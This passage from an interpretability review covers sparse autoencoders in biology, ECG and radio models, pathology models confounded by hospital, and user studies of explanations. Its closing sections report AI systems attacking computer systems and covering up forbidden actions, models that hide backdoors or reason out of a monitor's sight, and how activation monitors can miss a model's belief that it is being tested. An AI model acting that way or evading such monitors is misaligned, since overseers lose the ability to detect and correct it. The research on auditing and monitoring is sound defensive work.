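Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder. The evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. Only two or three features changed for the average suppressed gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets, and the database of targets is incomplete. He also used only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity, and did not run this test on scGPT. The result still shows that half of a model's features can match biological databases while the model represents little or nothing about which genes control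 which.

### Concepts that no database contains

Matching features to annotations can only identify concepts that biologists have already recorded. Suppose a feature correctly marks a binding site in 40 proteins, but the database lists the site in only 10 of them. The precision is then 0.25 and the recall 1, so the F1 score is 0.4 and the feature gets no label. If the database doesn't list the site at all, the score is 0, the same as for a feature that responds to noise. A label is therefore evidence that a feature is meaningful, but a feature without one may be meaningful too. For this reason, Lu and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds.

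This affects most features. Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20% of Simon and Zou's features. Databases of some kinds of site are also very small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

The features that matter most for a question can be unlabelled. Migliorini and colleagues used their features to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, which is closely related to potency. Of the ten most influential features at each layer, most were active on the small molecule rather than the protein. The researchers could not name these features because few annotations exist for small molecules.

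Some methods reduce the dependence on labels. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, describe 1,200 features, then tested how well the descriptions predicted each feature's activity on other proteins. The median correlation was 0.72. An accurate prediction shows that a feature responds to something consistent, even if it has no official name. However, Claude also received Swiss-Prot information about the proteins, so the method still draws on existing annotations. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) combines more than 20 sources of annotation with a comparison of the local structures where a feature is active. If those structures line up, the feature may represent an uncatalogued structural element. *ProtSAE* (2025), by contrast, uses known annotations while training the dictionary. This should make the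 features easier to name, but it ties them more closely to what biologists already know.

To confirm a new concept, someone has to test it in a laboratory. RumiFold predicted, for example, that a mouse protein called DORIP1 might cut other proteins. The prediction depended mostly on two amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but close together in the predicted structure. A separate classifier built on the same model gave this function a low score, and nobody has yet tested whether DORIP1 has it.

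## Physical signals and medical images

A radio waveform has no parts that most people could name, unlike a protein with its binding sites or a molecule with its methyl groups. Someone looking through a cluster of waveforms may therefore have no idea what they have in common. Naming concepts in advance doesn't help much either, because people need a concept before they can collect examples of it. But engineers and doctors can compare a network's activations with measurements such as the strength of the noise or the timing of a heartbeat.

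### Noise levels in a radio receiver

A radio receiver has to recover the bits that a transmitter sent, after noise, reflections and movement have distorted the signal. DeepRx is a neural network that does this. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) clustered its activations in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*. They simulated the signals, so they knew the conditions behind each one, including the signal-to-noise ratio, the speed of the user's device, and the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the reflections arrive.

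They started from the activation patterns of Bäuerle and colleagues, which summarise each channel of a layer by its average value. An average can hide a lot. If half of a channel's values are −1 and half are 1, its average is 0, the same as for a channel that is 0 everywhere. Tuononen and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions:

1. Rescale each channel to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the signals.
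2. For each signal, place a small bell curve on every value in the channel and add the curves up. The result is a smooth estimate of how the values are distributed.
3. Read off the height of this curve at fixed points, and join the readings from all channels into one list.
4. Measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between lists, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Then cluster the signals with HDBSCAN.

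No stable clusters appeared. With the settings that Bäuerle and colleagues recommend, the original method left 59% to 97% of the radio signals outside any cluster, and the new version didn't solve the problem. Other settings put nearly all the signals into one large cluster, and scores for cluster quality stayed close to zero. The original method also left 73% to 95% of photographs unclustered in ResNet-50, so the readable patterns it finds there may describe only a small minority of inputs.

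When Tuononen and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions, the signals formed a continuous path ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. The new version produced two paths, which joined where the noise was strongest. The type of simulated radio channel made some difference when noise was low, while speed and delay spread had little influence.

A continuous path is plausible because conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise, without switching methods at a threshold. Such a path also shows how clusters can mislead. Suppose ten signals have ratios equal to the whole numbers from 0 to 9, and their activations are evenly spaced in the same order. K-means with two groups would separate 0–4 from 5–9, putting the neighbouring signals at 4 and 5 in different groups even though nothing in the network would correspond to the border.

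The map does not prove that DeepRx learned about noise. Noise changes the input itself, so an untrained network might arrange the signals in much the same order. Reducing the activations to two dimensions can also distort their arrangement. An untrained receiver would be a useful baseline.

The clusters did help to detect unfamiliar signals. Tuononen and colleagues tested signals with a delay spread outside the training range, which ideally should not fit into any cluster. The original method placed 15.6% of them in a cluster, and the new version placed only two. But the new version rejected 21% of familiar signals, compared with 8% for the original.

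### Features of a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording has twelve traces, called leads, which show the activity from different angles. Each beat starts with a small bump called the P wave. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the main pumping chambers contract, and a broader bump, the T wave, appears as they recover. Cardiologists can therefore name a place in the signal even when the particular shape there has no name.

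*CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) uses these places to name the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CSFM, a six-layer network that had learned from the recordings of about 1.7 million people. CSFM cuts each of the 12 leads of a ten-second recording into 100 pieces of 100 milliseconds and produces an activation for each of the 1,200 pieces. The dictionary for the last layer has 8,192 features, and an average of 128 are active on each piece. About a fifth of the features are never active.

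To name a feature, Duan and colleagues took the eight recordings that activated it most and measured how its activity was spread over the leads. If one lead had more than half of the activity, they named the feature after that lead. They then lined up the beats at the tip of the QRS spike and averaged the activity at each position before and after it. They assigned a feature that peaked one piece before the tip to the start of the QRS complex, and one that peaked two pieces after it to the ST segment, the stretch between the spike and the T wave. They labeled features whose activity didn't follow the beat as "rhythm" features.

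These names don't depend on any diagnosis, but they are coarse. A normal QRS complex lasts about as long as one piece, so a name can't locate a feature within the complex. When a language model wrote more detailed descriptions, it gave two different features the same title, "aVR pre-QRS notch" (aVR is one of the leads).

Some features were easy to interpret with a cardiologist's vocabulary. One was active on the long flat stretches between beats in people with a slow heartbeat. Another was active on single beats that came too early and had an unusually wide spike, but not on the normal beats around them. The table compares the best feature for several conditions with the best single neuron in the same layer. Each score measures how well the feature's or neuron's activity separates recordings with the condition from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

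| Condition | Best feature | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|
| slow heartbeat | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| left bundle branch block (delayed signal to the left side) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| right bundle branch block | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| atrial fibrillation (irregular upper chambers) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| early extra beats | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| thickened left chamber | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The comparison somewhat favours the features, since there are 8,192 of them to choose from and only 768 neurons. The labels also came from keywords in reports generated by the ECG machines, so a high score partly reflects agreement with another program. Duan and colleagues addressed this by testing on 21,799 cardiologist-labelled recordings from another country. Without retraining, the best features scored an average of 0.83 on broad diagnoses, compared with 0.72 for the best neurons.

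The control was random noise rather than an untrained heart model. Some features might also appear in an untrained network, because a long gap between beats is visible in the raw trace. However, the average score for the best features across 16 diagnoses rose with depth, from 0.73 in the first layer to 0.88 in the last, which suggests that the later layers combine information that isn't available in any one piece of the signal.

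A language model also predicted how active each of 1,000 features would be on new recordings, using only the written descriptions. The median rank correlation with the real activity was 0.65, which is good for shapes that have no everyday names. But Duan and colleagues had first excluded features that were inactive, rare or spread over many leads, partly because descriptions of the spread-out ones had usually failed in a pilot. These exclusions left only 37% of the dictionary eligible.

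The intervention test is less informative than it appears. Duan and colleagues trained linear predictors on the last layer for four targets: left bundle branch block, a wide QRS complex, age, and death within a year. For each predictor, they found the feature that contributed most and gradually reduced it to zero in 80 recordings. The predictor's score fell every time, but removing a random feature or a feature for atrial fibrillation left it unchanged.

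This result follows largely from the set-up. If a feature has strength f and vector d, and the predictor has weights w, removing the feature changes the score by −f(w · d). The researchers chose the feature with the largest contribution, f(w · d), so the score had to fall. They chose the atrial fibrillation feature because its vector was at right angles to w, so removing it couldn't change the score. The test confirms that the last layer holds information about each target in a separable form. It can't show whether CSFM itself uses the removed feature, because no later layer of CSFM processes the edited activations.

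### When the hospital is the strongest likeness

Medical images have recognisable parts, but the most obvious similarity between two images may come from the equipment. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. Heatmaps and edited images suggested that the networks used cues such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which were shortcuts like the tag on the horse photographs.

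The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warned that even good results at a new hospital would not prove that a network relies on signs of disease, because a shortcut can also work there.

Pathology models, which turn microscope pictures of tissue into embeddings, have a similar problem on a larger scale. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 pictures of five types of cancer from five medical centres. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each picture and calculated

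R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

R is the average number of neighbours of the same type as an image, divided by the average number from the same centre. If those averages are 30 and 40, R is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When an image's neighbours in Phikon-v2 led to the wrong cancer being chosen, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

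Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count on both sides of this ratio, although they don't reveal which likeness matters more. The benchmark PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built from 34 medical centres, leaves them out. If SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease class from another centre, and OS the number with another class from the same centre, the robustness index is

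SO / (SO + OS)

All 20 models tested had shortcomings. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the source hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because it had learned to associate the source hospital's signature with healthy tissue.

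Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that this index can ignore most of the data. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node pictures, 54% to 90% of the pictures had no neighbours of either kind, depending on the model. They therefore searched further from each picture, measuring its average distance to the five nearest pictures with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and to the five nearest with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. If the second distance is smaller, the hospital outweighs the disease for that picture.

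| Model | Tumour or normal, accuracy | Hospital, accuracy | Pictures where the hospital outweighs the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98% | 93% | 9% |
| Virchow2 | 99% | 96% | 13% |
| UNI2-h | 99% | 99% | 37% |
| UNI | 98% | 100% | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95% | 100% | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on ordinary photographs) | 92% | 91% | 35% |

All the models received the same pictures, so the range from 9% to 99% reflects differences between the networks, which clustering the raw pictures could not have revealed. Even a network trained on ordinary photographs detects the hospital's signature, but some pathology models give it far more weight than others.

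Despite these figures, Hibou-L separates tumours from normal tissue with 97% accuracy. Most of a picture's nearest neighbours share both its hospital and its diagnosis, so a classifier based on neighbours still works. Such a classifier becomes unreliable when hospital and diagnosis are correlated, for example when one hospital supplies most of the cancers and another most of the healthy tissue. Camelyon was the hardest of the three collections that Grisi and colleagues tested. On the other two, the disease outweighed the hospital for the typical picture in all but one case, though every model had some pictures for which it did not.

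### Training on matched pictures

Researchers can reduce the effect by specifying which images the network should treat as alike. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a dataset that shows the same pieces of tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners, with neighbouring slices used for different stains. During training, the network must match a piece of tissue under one combination of stain and scanner to the same piece under another, choosing from 900 candidates. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so the network cannot use either to identify the match.

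The robustness index rose for all seven models, from 0.47 to 0.84 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.86 to 0.91 for Virchow2. Accuracy at classifying tissue from its neighbours hardly changed. The researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep, which somewhat inflates the result. But the models also became better at matching tissue across scanners and stains they had not trained on. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar gain with another method, with the average rising from 0.72 to 0.87 across ten models.

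### What a concept analysis adds

Embeddings that group tissue mainly by hospital can still contain accurate information about disease. The distance between two embeddings mixes disease and staining, but a dictionary can give them separate vectors, as with the animal and the background in the toy pictures. If a sparse autoencoder finds one feature for tumour cells and another for a purplish stain, a pathologist can check which of them contributes to a diagnosis. In one pathology model, individual features correlated strongly with counts of particular cell types, such as plasma cells. *EXPOSE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to pathology models, aiming to make their embeddings robust as well as explainable.

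Concept methods can still inherit bias from differences between hospitals, which may account for much of the variation that a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct. If a doctor collects examples of a tumour from one hospital and counterexamples from another, the resulting concept vector will point partly towards the first hospital's stain, an entanglement that Nicolson and colleagues describe.

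The examples used to interpret a feature can also share a stain. *SCALE* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on UNI2-h and represents each feature by the ten pictures that activate it most. To edit an embedding, it uses the average strength of every feature across those ten pictures. Suppose the ten pictures for a tumour feature all come from a hospital with a purplish stain, so the average strength is 1 for both "tumour" and "purple". Moving the embedding of a healthy tissue picture towards this average adds the stain along with the tumour, and either could change the diagnosis.

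A simple check would be to count how many hospitals the ten pictures come from. The matched pictures would allow a stricter check, because a feature for tissue structure should keep about the same strength when only the scanner changes.

### The "Actually Smart Hans" problem

A network that relies on hospital stains or X-ray markers has the Clever Hans problem, in which it succeeds for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite possibility, that a network may succeed by relying on a real regularity that holds widely but for which people have no concept. Its predictions would then be right, but scientists couldn't understand why or build a theory from them.

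Boge argues that networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than full concepts. These are parts that serve as a concept within one task but lack its connections to other concepts. For instance, a network might use a particle's mass to classify collisions without representing what particles are or how they decay. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because such a network could not explain an unfamiliar regularity to anyone.

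His main evidence comes from particle physics. In a 2014 study by Baldi and colleagues, a deep network learned to pick out simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. Physicists usually give such classifiers extra quantities calculated from the basic measurements, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed. Adding these quantities improved the deep network only modestly, and it did worse with these quantities alone. It had apparently learned much of the same information from the basic measurements. In a second simulation, its advantage over simpler classifiers was less clear.

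Chang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2018 with a method called data planing, which removes the information in one known quantity:

1. Sort the simulated collisions into narrow ranges of the quantity, such as mass.
2. Weight each collision by 1 divided by the number in its range. If one range has 200 collisions and another has 50, the weights are 1/200 and 1/50, so both ranges count equally.
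3. Measure how well the network can still tell the two kinds of collision apart.

In one simulated model, the network did no better than chance once Chang and colleagues removed the mass. In another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons flew apart before the network fell to chance. Quantities that physicists already understood therefore accounted for the network's success in both cases. If the network had still done better than chance, it would have been using some other regularity, so the method can detect an unnamed regularity without identifying it.

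Identifying a concept in a network is harder. SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues published in 2020, learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum from its earlier positions. Of the three neurons in its narrowest layer, one followed the pendulum's damping, another followed the spring constant in its equation of motion, and the third was hardly active. Boge notes that these correspondences were easy to recognise because the researchers already knew which quantities to plot the activations against.

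The study of radio receivers had the same advantage. Tuononen and colleagues could colour their map by signal-to-noise ratio because the simulator recorded it. If the path had followed a quantity that nobody had measured, they would have seen a smooth curve but could not have explained it. The names in *CADENCE* partly solve this problem. They locate a feature in a lead and a phase of the beat even when no diagnosis matches it, so a cardiologist knows where to look but not what the shape means.

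An unnamed feature that predicts disease could reflect a spurious correlation or a real sign of disease. In a pathology model, it might reflect the scanner used or a tissue pattern that no pathologist has described, and either could produce good accuracy on the original data. Imaging the same tissue with another scanner would help rule out the scanner, but identifying the pattern would take new research on the tissue.

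## Which explanations help people find things out?

People use explanations to predict what a network will do, to find its faults, and to discover something new in the data. An explanation can be good for one purpose and useless for another. For example, if a feature in a pathology model depends on which scanner made the image, knowing this helps someone predict errors at a new hospital, but it reveals nothing about cancer.

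### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test six kinds of heatmap. They measured how well people learned to predict a classifier's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Each person went through three rounds with two steps:

1. Study five pictures with the classifier's answers. Most groups also saw a heatmap for each picture, while a baseline group saw none.
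2. Look at seven new pictures without heatmaps, and predict what the classifier will answer.

Hiding the heatmaps in the second step matters because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anything about the classifier. The usefulness of an explanation is then

Utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

About 240 people took part in each of three tasks. The first used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by outline. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. In the first and third tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so knowing the animals didn't help.

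In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues later gave the same tasks to people who were shown concepts as explanations. One version showed only the image crops that represented each concept, and the full version added a heatmap for each. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, in percent. The "unrelated heatmap" highlights whatever tends to catch the eye, without using the classifier.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
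|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| unrelated heatmap | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| plain gradients | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap from a late layer) | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| ACE concepts | 71 | 79 | 47 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 85 | 85 | 53 |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 94 | 86 | 52 |

In the husky and wolf task, concept crops alone were only slightly better than the best heatmap, and most of CRAFT's advantage came from adding heatmaps to the crops. This favours combining the two kinds of explanation over replacing one with the other. In the leaf task, CRAFT was about as good as plain gradients, which were among the worst methods in the husky and wolf task. Fel and colleagues reused the earlier study's results for the heatmaps and the baseline, so differences of a point or two mean little.

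None of the explanations helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps fail there because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, which fits this idea. But concepts are supposed to show what the evidence is, and people who saw them did worse than people who saw no explanation. Either these concepts were too coarse to separate one fox's ears from another's, or the classifier's mistakes follow no rule that people can learn from 15 pictures.

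Colin and colleagues also scored the heatmaps on a common measure of faithfulness, which is how far the classifier's score falls when the pixels marked as most important are removed. These faithfulness scores did not predict well which heatmaps helped people, and the relation may even have been negative. One possible reason is that a faithful explanation can be too complicated to use. A list of all the network's weights would be completely faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. The measure may also be flawed, since removing pixels makes pictures unnatural.

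### Recognising a concept

Many user studies test something easier, whether people can tell what a concept is. Fel and colleagues showed people five crops from one class, four of them from the same concept, and asked for the odd one out. The 36 machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing. When CRAFT used an earlier layer to split the concepts into narrower ones, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

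Newer studies have refined this kind of test. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it matched. They also described each concept they recognised in a word or two. *ConEx* measured how similar these descriptions were across people for the same concept, and how similar they were between different concepts. The second measure guards against names such as "part of a dog", which everyone could give to every concept in the class.

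*FaCT* (2025) tested whether heatmaps make concepts easier to interpret. Participants rated each concept using the ten pictures that activated it most, shown with or without heatmaps, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept. The survey had 460 questions divided among ten groups, but only 38 people completed it, so each question received about four answers.

Someone can recognise a concept and still fail to predict what the network will do. People may agree on a name that doesn't match what the network detects, a risk Bäuerle and colleagues raised about activation patterns. *VisionLogic* (2025) still uses the stricter task, in which people study explanations and then predict the classifier's decisions.

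*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compares heatmaps, concepts and prototypes directly, but it uses mock-ups that the researchers designed, which gives them close control over what each person sees. The study can show which format people find easier to use, but not whether a real method would find the right concept in a real network.

### Finding faults

The husky and wolf task comes from a 2016 study by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who asked people whether they trusted the classifier before and after seeing explanations. The explanations helped people notice that the classifier relied on the background. Colin and colleagues preferred to test whether people could predict the classifier's output, because a person can lose trust in a classifier without understanding it.

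That fault is easy to see once someone points to the snow. Colin and colleagues also describe a study that used artificial pictures so that the researchers knew exactly which features biased the classifier. People identified these features no better with concepts or counterfactuals than with no explanation. This agrees with the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people shown heatmaps did little better than guessing.

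The investigator of a language model is now often another AI system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. An agent can read far more descriptions than a person can, so this result doesn't show that the descriptions would help a human investigator as much.

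Investigators can also compare a model before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this neuron by neuron for models that had learned hidden behaviours, such as backdoors. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find the behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and testing only the model's answers could miss this.

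### Acting on known concepts

Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are useful for such work. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the answer depends on whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A researcher checking whether a text mentions dogs knows the concept in advance, while one studying what popular headlines have in common has to find it. That concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

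Peng and colleagues point out that the best-known negative results all concern known concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. The features gave no advantage over the activations, even when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

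Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder detected the concepts less well than four simpler methods, including a linear classifier on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present. They also tested steering, for example by asking the model where to go today while trying to make it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. An automated judge scored whether the answer was fluent, addressed the question and included the concept. Putting the concept in the prompt worked better than strengthening its feature, and so did training the model further on suitable answers. Prompting also worked better than steering with regions.

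Autoencoder features do poorly at detection because they are computed from the activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. A classifier that works directly on the activations avoids this loss. In principle, features could still help when there are few labelled examples, because a classifier with fewer relevant numbers to consider might learn faster. Their poor results with scarce labels are therefore stronger evidence against them than their poor results with plentiful labels. For steering, Peng and colleagues note that language models are trained heavily to follow instructions, so a prompt is hard to beat.

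After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng and colleagues don't rule out better results in future, and they cite work in which choosing features more carefully improved steering. But Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons, which need no dictionary or labels, steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a known concept with good labels, an ordinary classifier is still hard to improve on.

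### Discovering unknown concepts

Researchers have to supply the concept for a simple classifier, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts, from which they can pick the ones that answer their question. Peng and colleagues see this as the autoencoder's main advantage.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and it ended that line with "rabbit". This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance instead of choosing it at the end of the line, and interventions supported this reading. The "rabbit" feature had to be precise to be useful here, because a feature that responded to any animal would not have shown whether the model had already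 chosen the word.

The other example is hypothesis generation, which Movva and colleagues (2025) developed for large collections of text. To find out what makes people click on a headline, for instance, the method works as follows:

1. Turn each headline into an embedding, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature. The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".

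Researchers can then check the hypothesis without the autoencoder by labelling the headlines for surprise and comparing their clicks. Suppose 1,000 headlines express surprise and the feature is active on only 600 of them. It would miss 400 headlines if used as a detector, but it only has to suggest surprise as a hypothesis, because the labelling will find the rest. The check should use headlines that weren't used to choose the feature, since some features will predict clicks by chance.

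Movva and colleagues compared this method with choosing directly among the numbers in the embedding, asking a language model for hypotheses, counting short strings of words, and using topic models. Topic models describe each text as a mixture of topics, each made up of words that tend to occur together. According to Peng and colleagues, the autoencoder gave more statistically significant hypotheses than these alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful. They argue that keywords and topics are too imprecise for many of the concepts in a text. Of these comparisons, the one with topic models is closest to a test against clustering. Movva is also an author of the position paper, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

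Researchers have used the same approach to find features that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, in data meant for training language models. People often preferred toxic answers and often passed over answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Features also revealed that a larger version of the OLMo2 language model handled archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", better than a smaller one.

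The objections to sparse autoencoders based on random networks matter less for this kind of discovery. A hypothesis about headlines is not about the embedding model, which is only a tool for finding it. If the pattern holds in the labelled headlines, it doesn't matter whether the feature came from the model's training or from the structure of the text. The claim in the rabbit example is about the network itself, so testing it required interventions on the network.

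Checking a hypothesis can reveal that it's wrong, but it can't recover a concept that never got a feature. The experiments with planted features showed that rare concepts are especially likely to be missing.

### Clusters and features in three years of posts

Researchers who want to learn about the texts could cluster the same embeddings instead of training an autoencoder on them. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a study of 137,154 posts from that Reddit forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Their sparse autoencoder had 128 features, with four active on each post. They excluded 42 features that were too general, too rare or outside their focus, and had a language model label every post for the other 86.

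Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The rise began soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and posts about attachment to the chatbot followed a similar trend at first. Dai and colleagues also designed a method for monitoring such trends as they happen, which didn't require anyone to know in advance that therapy was worth tracking. It could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

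To test whether these themes depended on the autoencoder, Dai and colleagues also ran k-means with 128 clusters and PCA with 64 directions, counting the two ends of each direction separately. They matched the results in four steps:

1. Record how strongly each feature scores on every post. For k-means, the score is higher the closer a post lies to the cluster's centre.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the scores of each autoencoder feature and those of each cluster.
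3. Shuffle the scores among the posts to find out how similar unrelated features can look by chance, and keep only pairs above that level.
4. Count the features that match one cluster each, those involved in matches with several partners, and those with no match.

| Result | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| one-to-one matches | 83 | 76 |
| other autoencoder features with a match | 39 | 42 |
| other features of the alternative with a match | 35 | 44 |
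| found only by the autoencoder | 6 | 10 |
| found only by the alternative | 10 | 8 |

The themes that mattered most to the study, such as therapy, appeared with all three methods. Dai and colleagues conclude that their findings reflect stable structure in the posts and don't depend on sparse autoencoders. This agreement is good evidence for broad themes. With 128 features and four per post, the average feature covers about 4,300 posts, and several methods can often find groups of that size easily. K-means would probably have been enough for a first survey of what people are discussing.

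The agreement may be looser than you would infer from the number 83. With so many posts, the correlation between a feature and a shuffled one is typically about 0.003, so two features can pass the test even if they resemble each other only weakly. The unmatched features are also hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues attribute them to the randomness of the algorithms, and comparing two runs of the same autoencoder would show how many to expect from randomness alone.

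The comparison also avoids clustering's usual disadvantage. Ordinary k-means assigns each post to one cluster, but here every post had a score for every cluster, so a post about therapy and login problems could score well on both. All three methods used the same embeddings, so they would all miss anything the embedding model failed to capture.

The main open question is how clusters and dictionary features compare on finer concepts. Giving every combination of concepts its own cluster soon becomes impractical, while a larger dictionary can give a rare concept its own feature. This may explain why Movva and colleagues found that dictionary features had an advantage over topic models when they needed precise predictors of an outcome, even though k-means recovered much the same broad themes from Reddit. Comparing the hypotheses produced by thousands of features with those produced by thousands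 of clusters would test this directly.

### Translating activations into text

A dictionary gives people a list of features, each of which still needs a name. Natural language autoencoders skip this step by describing an activation in sentences. If V is the model that turns an activation a into text and R is the one that turns the text back into an activation, training tries to minimise the average of

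‖a − R(V(a))‖²

Both V and R start as copies of the language model under study, so they can already process ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in three Claude models that the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation implied it but didn't state it.

Such tools are central to the new priorities that Lindsey announced for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026. Turning activations into text is proving more practical than explaining a whole network. The team now wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

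Lindsey considers this urgent partly because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

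The team does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The training objective suggests one reason for caution, because a description can score well on it while being wrong about what the investigator wants to know. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether a model takes a conversation for a test, and the activation is (8, 1), where the 8 represents the topic and the 1 means that the model does take it for a test. A description that gets the topic right but says the conversation is real might lead to the reconstruction (8, −1). The squared error is 4, compared with a squared length of 65 for the activation, so the reconstruction is about 94% accurate by this measure.

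Investigators can check a suspicious description by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, using methods that included varying the prompts. Investigators have less reason to check a conversation whose description looks harmless, so a monitor's misses are harder to discover than its false alarms.
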